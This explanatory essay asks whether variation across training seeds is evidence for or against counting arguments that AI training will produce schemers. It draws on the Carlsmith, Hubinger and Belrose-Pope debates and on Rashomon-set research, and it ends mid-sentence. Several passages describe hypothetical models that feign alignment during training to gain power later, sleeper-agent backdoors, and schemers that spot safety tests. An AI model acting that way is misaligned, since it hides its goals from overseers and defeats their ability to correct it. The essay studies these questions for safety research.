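# Do different training runs learn the same thing? Seed variation as evidence about counting arguments for scheming

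## Training seeds and the counting argument for scheming

A training seed is a number that fixes the controlled randomness in the training of a neural network, usually the network's initial settings and the order of its data. Two networks that differ only in their seed often reach nearly the same test score, but they can still work differently inside or act differently on inputs unlike their training data. This variation bears on a dispute in AI safety about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. Some people argue that scheming is likely because so many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training. Critics of this counting argument answer that the number of such goals matters little if training is much more likely to produce some outcomes than others. Comparing networks trained with different seeds is one way to find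 out which outcomes are more likely.

### From random weights to a finished network

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples from a shuffled dataset and scores the outputs. It then calculates which slight change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, describes it as a search that repeats the same steps millions or billions of times. The final weights determine the network's input-output function, which gives an output for every possible input. A run is one execution of the whole process.

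The program uses the seed to generate its random numbers, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. If engineers randomly flip and crop training images or randomly switch off units during training, the seed determines those choices too.

Fixing the seed does not make a training run fully reproducible. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of addition (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026). A graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the pieces can change from one execution to the next, even with the same seed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that the only way to control this effect in the software library they tested was to switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15%. Switching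 it off helps only when the runs use the same type of GPU. Across different types, trained models can have similar accuracy but very different predictions, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

Training amplifies rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen took an image classifier and changed one of its initial weights by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network classified 41.27% of test images correctly and the original 30.85%. By the end of training, their accuracies were 90.12% and 90.0%. Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Pairs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of test images, and pairs that differed only in low-level GPU arithmetic disagreed on 10.5%, while accuracy varied by only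 about a quarter of a percentage point.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all other randomness and got the same divergence by slightly changing a single weight early in training, but a change that small no longer had this effect later on. Summers and Dinneen saw the effect decline much more slowly. Accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness began after 50 of 500 passes as when it was there from the start. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on after it began, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network only once.

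Two runs from one seed can therefore end far apart. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how far in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They repeated the training of a language model twice from its original seed, gave all the models the same safety training, and recorded how often each one failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. After correction for sampling noise, these rates correlated across prompts at 0.844 for models from same-seed runs and 0.814 for models from different seeds. Sharing a seed made the models only slightly more alike, so the natural unit of comparison is the run, and changing the seed is a convenient way to get a new run.

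### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. Chang and colleagues started with base models pretrained on 100 billion word fragments, then trained them on example answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers to the same request.

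The phrase "different seeds" is ambiguous because each training stage has its own seed. A new pretraining seed gives a new base model. In Chang and colleagues' setup, a new fine-tuning seed changes only the order of the fine-tuning examples, because the starting weights come from the base model. Two models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed therefore share nearly all of their training. They also start fine-tuning from a more stable network. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude less sensitive to small disturbances than randomly initialized ones, although in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable again.

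### Two rules that fit the same data

A test score measures a network's performance on examples that the developers held back from training. These examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so the score may not show how the network behaves on other kinds of input (its out-of-distribution behavior).

In an example from Cotra, a network learns to recognize "thneebs", an invented category. Suppose every thneeb in the training data is both red and, say, star-shaped, while nothing else is either. The rules "red things are thneebs" and "stars are thneebs" both get every training case right, and a test set from the same source will not separate them. They give opposite answers on a blue star or a red circle, and nothing in the data favors one over the other. Most people would go by shape. Cotra writes that a neural network would likely go by color, and Hubinger (2022), in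 *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, says that gradient descent finds the color rule every time in a nearly identical example.

Something other than the data must cause such a preference. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learning process to favor one solution over another that fits the observed data equally well. Comparing runs with different seeds can reveal this bias. If a hundred such runs all learned the color rule, the training process would have a strong bias toward color. If sixty learned the color rule and forty the shape rule, random differences between runs would determine which rule each one learned, because the data and training process together would not.

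### Scheming, and the argument from counting

The problem of scheming is like the thneeb example, but with goals in place of rules. In *Scheming AIs*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) defines schemers as AIs that understand their own training process and seek reward in it specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. This excludes an AI that merely pretends to share its developers' aims, and one that seeks reward for its own sake. Some later writers use the word more loosely. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), for example, uses it for any covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but the counting argument is about schemers in Carlsmith's sense.

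One of Cotra's hypothetical cases shows how a schemer might arise. A model learns to design drugs, and because understanding physics and chemistry nearly always helps early on, it comes to seek that understanding for its own sake. Later it becomes capable enough to realize that it is in training and that its developers would change this motivation if they noticed it. So it acts exactly as a helpful model would until it is out of their control. Developers cannot distinguish such a model from a sincerely helpful one by its behavior in training, and Hubinger concludes that inductive bias must determine which of the two training produces.

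The counting argument is an attempt to judge, without knowing training's inductive bias, whether a schemer or a non-schemer is the more likely result. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith argues that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to value the coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer, he argues, can value almost anything beyond the training task, because scoring well now serves nearly any long-term goal, as long as scheming works as a strategy.

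The strict version predicts that SGD will probably produce a schemer because more of the high-scoring models are schemers. This follows if SGD is about equally likely to land on any individual high-scoring model, which Carlsmith doubts. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a diner who prefers Mexican food will still eat Mexican. He also works through an example with an invented ratio of 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can rule out half the remaining goals, a hundred steps in the right direction cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

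Carlsmith also gives a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He grants that this argument is "unprincipled and informal", but says it is the version that moves him. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that a model would be scheming if it were goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and trained by standard methods.

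Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning falsely predicts that training will nearly always produce overfitted networks, which memorize their training data without learning the general pattern. A network that has learned the pattern must give fairly specific answers on new inputs, while an overfitted one can give any answer, so there are far more overfitted solutions. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 different functions fit the training set perfectly, and almost all of them fail on nearly every other problem. The trained network still generalized, and not because networks are unable to represent the functions that fail. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks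 that were near perfect on the training data and no better than chance on a test set. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD does not draw anything like randomly from the functions that fit, and that what matters is which solutions it favors. They apply the same point to the hazy version of the counting argument, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The reply succeeds against arguments that count functions, but it is weaker against arguments that count weight settings, which Hubinger and others defended in the comments under the post. Many weight settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have the most settings. Counting weight settings would therefore predict generalization, as observed. It is unclear whether it would also predict scheming, because nobody knows how much of weight space schemers take up.

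### Repeated runs as samples

So both sides need to know which solutions training prefers, and the direct way to find out is to train many times and count the results. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) for small networks on binary classification tasks, such as telling two groups of images apart. In each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from fresh random weights, stopped each one when it first scored perfectly on the training data, and recorded its answers on a fixed test set as a string of zeros and ones. They treated each distinct string as one function and used its share of the runs to estimate the probability that SGD finds that function.

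They compared this with the probability that randomly drawn, untrained weights would give the same function, counting only draws that fit the training data. (They estimated this second probability with a mathematical approximation, since random draws almost never fit.) It varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude across functions, and most of it was concentrated in a tiny fraction of them, which were simple and made few errors. SGD mostly found those same functions, at similar rates. For these networks, then, counting weight settings gave a good first estimate of what training produces, which supports Hubinger's repair of the argument as much as it supports Belrose and Pope's attack on the original. But the method distinguishes functions only by their answers on an ordinary test set, which can miss a lot, as the thneeb example shows.

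Statisticians call the near-best models in a given class its Rashomon set, and repeated runs show which part of that set training reaches. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on how far the details of training shape the final model, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) ask how much the final models differ when only the seed changes. They also ask whether "deceptiveness" and "goal" vary across runs in more capable systems.

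An answer depends on what counts as a difference. Two runs can have the same solution in at least five senses:

- Their predictions match: the two networks give the same outputs on ordinary test inputs. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this, as the 10.7% disagreement between Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers shows.
- Their representations match. A representation is the pattern of activity inside a network when it processes an input, and two such patterns can be alike even if the individual units that carry them are in a different order.
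- They use the same algorithm, meaning the same steps from input to output. Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, stress that equally accurate models can rely on different mechanisms, though they also note that ordinary training on one dataset often leads to similar biases.
- Their out-of-distribution behavior matches, so that both call the red circle a thneeb, or neither does.
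- They have the same goals. A schemer and a sincerely helpful model could agree on every training and test input and differ here, and philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether a network's goal is anything over and above its pattern of behavior.

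## What variation between runs would and would not show

Suppose a developer trains the same model twenty times with different seeds, and the twenty models act differently on unfamiliar inputs. To get from there to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer, the developer needs five premises:

1. Runs on the same data end in different solutions.
2. The solutions differ in ways that the data did not settle.
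3. The differences extend to the models' goals.
4. The goals that training reaches include schemers' goals.
5. Schemers' goals carry much of the probability, so a large share of runs would end with one.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. In his counting argument, Carlsmith moves almost directly from the variety of goals that fit the training data to premise 5, without mentioning seeds.

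### The evidence each premise needs

Evidence for premise 1 has to be a difference between runs in outputs or internal workings. A difference in weights is not enough, because almost any two runs end with different weights, and different weights can compute the same function. The difference also has to exceed measurement noise. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a single model may answer the same question differently the second time. One run per method is not enough either. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward, for each of two reward rules. Under the rule that rewarded accuracy, one behavioral effect came out at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher with only one run could have confidently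 reported either a positive or a negative effect.

No dataset strictly determines the answer for an input outside it, so a more practical test for premise 2 is whether more data of the same kind would remove the difference. If two classifiers disagree about a blurry photo of a cat, at least one is wrong, and more labeled photos of cats would tend to correct it. But more red, star-shaped thneebs would never teach a network how to classify a red circle. Disagreements on an ordinary test set may mostly be mistakes like the one about the cat. To support premise 2, experimenters need inputs on which two rules that both fit the training data give opposite answers, and each network has to follow one of those rules consistently.

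Two models can also behave differently because one is less capable or misreads its situation. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence that each model competently pursues a different goal across many situations.

Evidence for premise 4 would be a schemer that arose in ordinary training, not just a demonstration that one could exist. Belrose and Pope point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that many of Goldstein's deliberately overfitted networks lie close, in weight space, to the networks that SGD finds, yet SGD does not end up at them. Deceptive models that researchers build on purpose are limited as evidence in a similar way. In the comments under the essay, Hubinger cited his team's Sleeper Agents experiments, in which further training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Another commenter objected that the team had deliberately trained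 the behavior in, and Hubinger agreed that they had not seen deception arise naturally. The experiments bear on whether a schemer would survive further training, but not on whether training would produce one.

Premise 5 is a claim about frequency. One confirmed schemer in a thousand runs would establish premise 4 but count against premise 5. A handful of runs is too few to tell a rare outcome from an impossible one.

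### What agreement between runs measures

The conclusion could be true without any variation between runs. All twenty models could be schemers with the same goal, which would make premises 1 to 3 false. Variation also would not guarantee the conclusion, because the twenty models could have twenty different goals, none of which gives a model any reason to seek power.

How often two runs agree does not determine how often training produces schemers. If a training process can end in several outcomes, with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, two independent runs both end in outcome 1 with probability *p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>, both end in outcome 2 with probability *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>, and the chance that they agree is the sum of all these squares. If 90% of runs produce schemers, two runs agree with probability 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.82. If only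 10% do, the probability is 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>2</sup>, which is also 0.82.

An agreement rate of 0.82 fits a schemer rate of either 10% or 90%, and further runs would only make the 0.82 more precise. The agreement rate measures how concentrated the outcomes are, but someone has to examine the models to find out which outcome is the common one. High agreement makes that examination more useful, because if runs nearly always match in this respect, developers can learn a great deal about the other models from a thorough study of one.

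The answer also depends on what counts as the same outcome. Suppose that 90% of runs produce schemers, spread evenly over a thousand different goals, and the other 10% all end with the intended goal. Two runs would share a goal only about 1% of the time (0.9<sup>2</sup>/1000 + 0.1<sup>2</sup>), but they would match on whether they were schemers 82% of the time. Their behavior in training could match every time, because schemers behave well there too. With the proportions reversed, two runs would share a goal about 81% of the time. A method for comparing goals directly could therefore distinguish these two cases, but a comparison of behavior in training could not.

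### Path dependence and its components

Seeds are only one of the details that might affect where training ends. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger call a model's sensitivity to all such details "path dependence" and break it into eight components. Seed experiments measure one of these, the variance across runs. Others include how much the result changes when two laboratories implement the same method slightly differently, and whether someone can predict the finished model by inspecting a half-trained one.

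When runs do differ, they may fall into a few distinct clusters or spread out along a spectrum. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine putting five closely related reasoning questions to several models. If there are clusters, each model might answer yes to all five or no to all five. With a few clusters, we can list the outcomes and give each a probability, as in the calculation above, but on a spectrum, whether two runs count as the same depends on the margin the experimenter chooses. Clusters may also be stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance during training fades, while a large disturbance permanently moves the model into another cluster.

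Another component is the survival of circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a recognizable part of a network's computation. If early circuits survive, whatever a network learns first will shape the finished model, and developers can look for bad goals while the model is still simple. Hebbar and Hubinger also consider the opposite case, in which some powerful general-purpose circuitry forms late in training and wipes out much of what came before. A safety property that had looked stable could then disappear near the end of training, possibly in every run.

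They suspect that the eight components tend to go together, but they call this a guess and say that the components may vary separately. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, found an example of separate variation in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each pair of networks began with identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits in the same sequence. Within 10,000 updates, both networks in 16 of the 20 pairs reached at least 97% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, and they disagreed on about 3% of test images. In five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, the difference in representations showed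 no sign of shrinking.

Reversing the order of the digits is a much larger disturbance than changing a seed. The lasting difference may also have had little practical importance. When Mutlu trained simple classifiers to read the digit from each network's internal activity, with 500 examples per digit, the two sets of classifiers had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. But the effects of training order clearly remained when the networks' own accuracies matched.

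Runs can agree across seeds and still be easy to steer to a different result. A commenter under the post trained a small network on toy data with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network drew a different boundary between its two categories from a network trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. The commenter argued that 99.9999999999999% of random starts could lead to one result while a simple nudge led to another. Someone else replied that this should not count as path dependence, because the path makes basically no difference in the runs that the process actually produces. They disagree partly about what "path dependence" means, but the possibility the commenter raised does limit what seeds can show. Seeds sample the ordinary randomness of one training recipe, and a small change to the recipe may lead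 to a result that no seed produced.

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger wrote as if we live in a "world" of either high or low path dependence. Robert Kirk, a doctoral student at University College London, objected in the comments that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not. Evidence of path dependence is easy to find, he wrote, especially in reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. Another commenter explained that in reinforcement learning the model's behavior affects what it later trains on, which does not happen when a model learns from a fixed body of text. One clear difference between two models can prove path dependence. Showing that a process is not path-dependent is much harder, because researchers would have to establish that the models are equivalent on basically all inputs,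 including those nobody has tested. They would also have to do so at a high level of abstraction, since the weights will almost certainly differ. Hubinger agreed that path dependence likely varies between processes, and suggested that developers could deliberately change it.

Later measurements support Kirk's view that the process matters. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random weights of different overall sizes, with ten seeds for each size. With plain SGD, small steps and batches of 128 images, the networks fit the training data almost perfectly from every starting size, but average test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. Training more than sixteen times as long barely changed this. The spread fell to 4.3 percentage points with Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, and to zero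 with a well-tuned form of SGD. The training recipe can therefore determine whether the same network and data are path-dependent in this respect. These figures concern only accuracy and the size of the starting weights, so they do not show that seeds stop mattering under the better recipes.

### Deceptive alignment with and without path dependence

Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that low path dependence, where all runs end in much the same place, is not reassuring. He uses "deceptive alignment" to mean roughly what Carlsmith means by scheming. He assumes training so varied and demanding that a model must fully understand what its developers want in order to do well. Three kinds of model could then succeed: one that has the developers' goal as its own, one that aims to find out what they want and do it, and one that has some other long-term goal but pretends to share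 theirs.

In Hubinger's high-path-dependence scenario, different runs can produce very different models, and the likeliest result is the one that training can reach most easily step by step. Early on, a model picks up proxies, which are rough goals that correlate with success, such as heading for the right side of the screen in a game where the coin is always there. Hubinger thinks training is unlikely to perfect these proxies before the model understands that it is in training, because each refinement improves performance less than the one before. A model that defers to its developers faces a similar problem, because it needs an exact specification of whose wishes count, and every error lowers performance. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother.

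He argues that the deceptive route requires only that the model come to care about its proxy over the long term. The model then has a reason to use everything it has learned about what training rewards. Its performance no longer depends on what the proxy is, so training stops correcting the proxy. Different runs could therefore produce models that have different goals but are all deceptive.

In the low-path-dependence scenario, every run arrives at essentially the same solution, which is determined by properties such as simplicity. Hubinger reasons that every successful model needs much the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so the difference in simplicity lies in the goal. An aligned model's goal has to specify what the developers want, however complicated that is, while a deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal available. Deceptive models are slower because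 they have to work out that they should play along, but he expects simplicity to matter more. Every seed would then produce a deceptive model, just as every seed gives the same result on color in his example. He leans slightly toward low path dependence, regards the two scenarios as ends of a continuum, and expects deceptive alignment by default in both.

In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Kirk (2023) makes the related point that a fine-tuning process that always leads to the same place is "not necessarily on a good path", and that developers would have less ability to redirect it. Variation can even help developers who plan to examine the insides of finished models and discard the bad ones, because they need runs that differ enough for some to pass.

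However, Kirk raised two objections to Hubinger's route to deception. First, he doubted that making a goal long-term is a simple change. A proxy such as "start wrapping up this task" is useful only near the end of a task, and it is not obvious how to extend it indefinitely. Second, he argued that a deceptive model has to represent what training rewards in order to appear aligned, so an aligned model could take that same representation as its goal with little added complexity. After talking to Hubinger, Kirk accepted that this second objection fails in the low-path-dependence scenario. In that scenario, a deceptive model's weights might hold little more than some basic physics, and the model would work out the rest as it runs, while an aligned model would have to store the developers' goal in full.

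Carlsmith raises a different difficulty, which is that gradient descent makes tiny changes that must each improve the score, and it is unclear whether such changes could lead from wanting gold coins now to wanting them forever. He still worries that because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them is probably close to whatever goal a model has. But the intended goal is probably close too, since training has pushed toward it from the start. For example, a model that values round gold things is not far from valuing gold coins. Carlsmith also allows that the path may not matter in the end, in which case runs would converge. Long training might turn a schemer into a model that just seeks reward, because scheming takes extra reasoning, or turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, because schemers can have simpler goals.

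### What consistent, sensible behavior would show

If the twenty models all treat unfamiliar inputs in the same sensible way, the natural conclusion is that the data and the inductive bias together determine how a model behaves. Belrose and Pope think that existing results in deep learning already support this. For example, wider networks can represent more functions that fail on new inputs, yet with suitable settings they never generalize worse than narrow ones and usually generalize better. They also hold that talking about an AI's goals is only a way of describing its patterns of behavior. If they are right, models that behave alike in every situation cannot have different hidden goals, and premise 3 fails along with premise 1.

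Such a result would most weaken reasoning from ignorance. The hazy counting argument holds only while nobody has a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers, and consistent good behavior across seeds might be such a reason. In his reply under the essay, Carlsmith agreed that good evidence of training disfavoring schemers could quickly outweigh any estimate based on counting. He denied that the absence of overfitting is such evidence, and extended his restaurant analogy to explain why. If a town has a thousand movie theaters and a hundred golf courses, and Bob goes golfing, anyone who bet on a movie was wrong but has learned little about where Bob eats. They would have learned more if Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants.

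To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, critics need to identify a property that training favors and that non-schemers have but schemers lack. Carlsmith thinks similar behavior on training and test inputs does not clearly qualify, because a schemer pursues its own goal on both. Simplicity may even favor schemers. Hubinger, who also replied in the comments, calls the lack of overfitting "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely", because he considers deception a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

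Belrose and Pope do suggest a property that might qualify. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. Repeated runs could test this if the test inputs gave the models an apparent chance to escape control or seize power. If the models from run after run declined, that would be evidence against schemers in particular, unlike agreement on ordinary test inputs. Hubinger recommends tests of this kind and expects them to expose some early deceptive models, but he thinks they will stop working once models are capable enough to recognize the tests.

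## Many models that fit equally well: Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

The counting argument starts from the claim that many different goals would fit the same training data. Statisticians have long known that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, even when the models are much simpler than neural networks. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories.

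Breiman's main example is linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables from 30, and many of the resulting formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three imaginary formulas of this kind. Only one of their 14 variables appears in more than one formula, so each formula gives a different answer about which variables matter.

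Breiman found the effect in neural networks too. He trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from new random weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. This was an early seed experiment, but he did not report how often the 32 solutions disagreed about individual cases.

### Defining the set

The formal definition of a Rashomon set (the near-best models in a class), given in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, by Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), needs a class of models *F*, a loss *L* that measures each model's error on a dataset, and a tolerance, written here as ε:

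*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*<sub>best</sub>) + ε }

If the loss is the share of wrong predictions and ε is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's.

Raising ε can only add models to the Rashomon set, and a large enough ε includes the whole class. Even when ε is zero, the set may contain several models that tie for the best performance. Enlarging the class can add or remove models, because it brings in new candidates but may also improve the best performance they are compared against. Suppose the best straight-line rule for separating two groups is wrong 20% of the time. It belongs to the Rashomon set of straight-line rules. If we also allow curved rules and one of them is wrong only 5% of the time, the straight line is no longer in the set unless ε is large enough to cover the difference.

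Researchers also differ over which model to compare the others with. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for example, uses a chosen reference model that performs well enough instead of the best one. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the amount of disagreement within the set varied considerably with the choice of performance measure. The number of models that fit the data is therefore undefined until someone specifies the class, the measure and the tolerance, and the counting argument for scheming does not specify any of them precisely.

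### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Two formulas can use different variables and still make the same predictions. When equally good models make different predictions about the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it, both relative to a baseline model, normally the one an organization would deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the organization switched to one other model in the set.

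For example, suppose three models predict whether each of ten people will be rearrested:

| Model | Differs from the baseline on | Wrong about | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | persons 1 and 3 | 8 of 10 |
| Rival A | persons 1 and 2 | persons 2 and 3 | 8 of 10 |
| Rival B | persons 3 and 4 | persons 1 and 4 | 8 of 10 |

Each rival corrects one of the baseline's errors and makes a new one. If these three models are the whole Rashomon set, ambiguity is 40%, because the predictions for four people depend on the choice of model. Discrepancy is 20%, because each rival changes two of the baseline's predictions. Discrepancy depends on which model is the baseline, though. The two rivals' predictions differ for all four people, so discrepancy would be 40% if the organization had deployed Rival A.

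Accuracy limits discrepancy. When every prediction is yes or no, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the two models' combined errors. If the baseline's error rate is *R*, a rival's is at most *R* + ε, so discrepancy is at most 2*R* + ε. In the example this comes to 40%, which is how much the two rivals disagree.

Marx and colleagues measured both quantities for models that predict whether people will reoffend or fail to appear in court. They used linear classifiers, which add up points for features such as age and prior offenses and compare the total with a threshold. These models are simple enough that they could search the whole Rashomon set instead of a sample. To measure ambiguity, they looked for the most accurate classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction for each person and checked whether it was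 within the tolerance.

One of their datasets came from the news organization ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7% of the people in the training data. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across all eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity also sometimes differed greatly between groups. When the models predicted rearrest for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* studied models that output a probability of rearrest and found a different pattern, with ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

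These are worst-case figures, because a person counts toward ambiguity if even one model in an enormous set would change their prediction, however unlikely anyone is to build that model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because many distinct models can still mostly agree.

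### Opportunity and arbitrariness

Much of the research on multiplicity concerns fairness. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) describe multiplicity as both an opportunity and a problem. A lender with many equally accurate models can choose one that treats demographic groups more equally. But another of those models might have approved an applicant whom the chosen model rejects, which makes the rejection hard to justify.

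In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that organizations using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones. The search matters because, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues, there is little reason to expect a model to be fair unless its developers define fairness and optimize for it. So the Rashomon set may contain fair models that ordinary training rarely produces.

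Requiring a model to treat groups equally can also make its decisions about individuals more arbitrary, and the people concerned tend to see this as unfair, according to research reviewed in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026). *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) argues that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a medical decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. It also found that models agreed more often on cases they were likely to get right, so disagreement may be a useful sign that a case is difficult. For criminal justice, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* suggests that ambiguous cases could be decided in the person's favor.

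Adding requirements does not necessarily leave a single model. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie on the ProPublica data by choosing the model with the smallest accuracy gap between African Americans and other groups, but 102 competing models were within 1% of the best on that criterion too. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data. It also notes that D'Amour and colleagues had linked multiplicity to underspecification.

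However, a large set of good models may not include one with the property someone wants. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues study decisions about who receives a limited resource, such as health care, and argue that the Rashomon set often fails to provide the fairness expected of it. One reason they give is that biases in society can cause every equally good model to rate some qualified people as risky.

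### Counting the good models

Ambiguity and discrepancy measure how much good models disagree, but not how common good models are. Semenova and colleagues defined the Rashomon ratio to measure this. It is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole model class. If the class is finite and every model has equal weight, the ratio is the fraction of models that are good.

They use the ratio to argue that simple, accurate models often exist. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. A random sample of 526 models is then more than 99% likely to include a good one. If the simple models are spread through the larger class roughly as a random sample would be, at least one of them is probably good. Rudin (2025), in a retrospective on Breiman's work, argues that researchers can achieve both accuracy and simplicity, which Breiman had thought were in conflict.

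The value of the Rashomon ratio depends on what one counts. Semenova and colleagues also define a version that treats all models with the same predictions as one, and they allow some functions to have more weight than others. The debate about overfitting included a dispute over the same choice, whether to count functions or parameter settings. The strict counting argument for scheming uses a similar fraction, the share of schemers among the models that fit. Neither fraction is a probability unless something picks models at random according to the chosen weighting.

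Noisy data tend to enlarge the Rashomon set. Data are noisy when the outcome depends partly on chance or on things nobody recorded, as rearrest does. Even the best model then makes many errors, and other models can do about as well by making different ones. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by randomly reversing up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets. They used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and recomputed the Rashomon set 25 times at each noise level. On average, the number of trees in the set increased with noise. The trees' predictions also became more varied in all but two datasets, which were probably already very noisy.

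The same work describes a less direct effect. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data than on their training data, so analysts who notice this switch to a simpler class, where good models make up a larger share. Allowing deeper decision trees enlarges the class, but most of the added trees are bad. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the class became more complex. Semenova, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

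### What training can reach

Marx and colleagues also tried measuring multiplicity on the ProPublica data with less computation. They trained 1,100 linear classifiers with standard software, changing only the penalties on large weights. In this pool, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy was 7%, compared with 44% and 17% for the full set. They concluded that such a pool can reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

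Changing the seed would have shown even less. With a fixed penalty, this kind of training normally has a single best solution and reaches it from any starting point, so every seed would give the same model. Two hundred seeds could agree perfectly even though 44% of the predictions depended on which good model someone chose. Seeds sample only a training process's reachable set, which is the set of solutions it produces with non-negligible probability over seeds, so they are a poor way to find every model that fits.

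For neural networks, the clearest evidence of a gap between the two sets comes from the deliberately overfitted networks that Belrose and Pope cited in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a team that included Tom Goldstein, made them by "poisoning" the loss:

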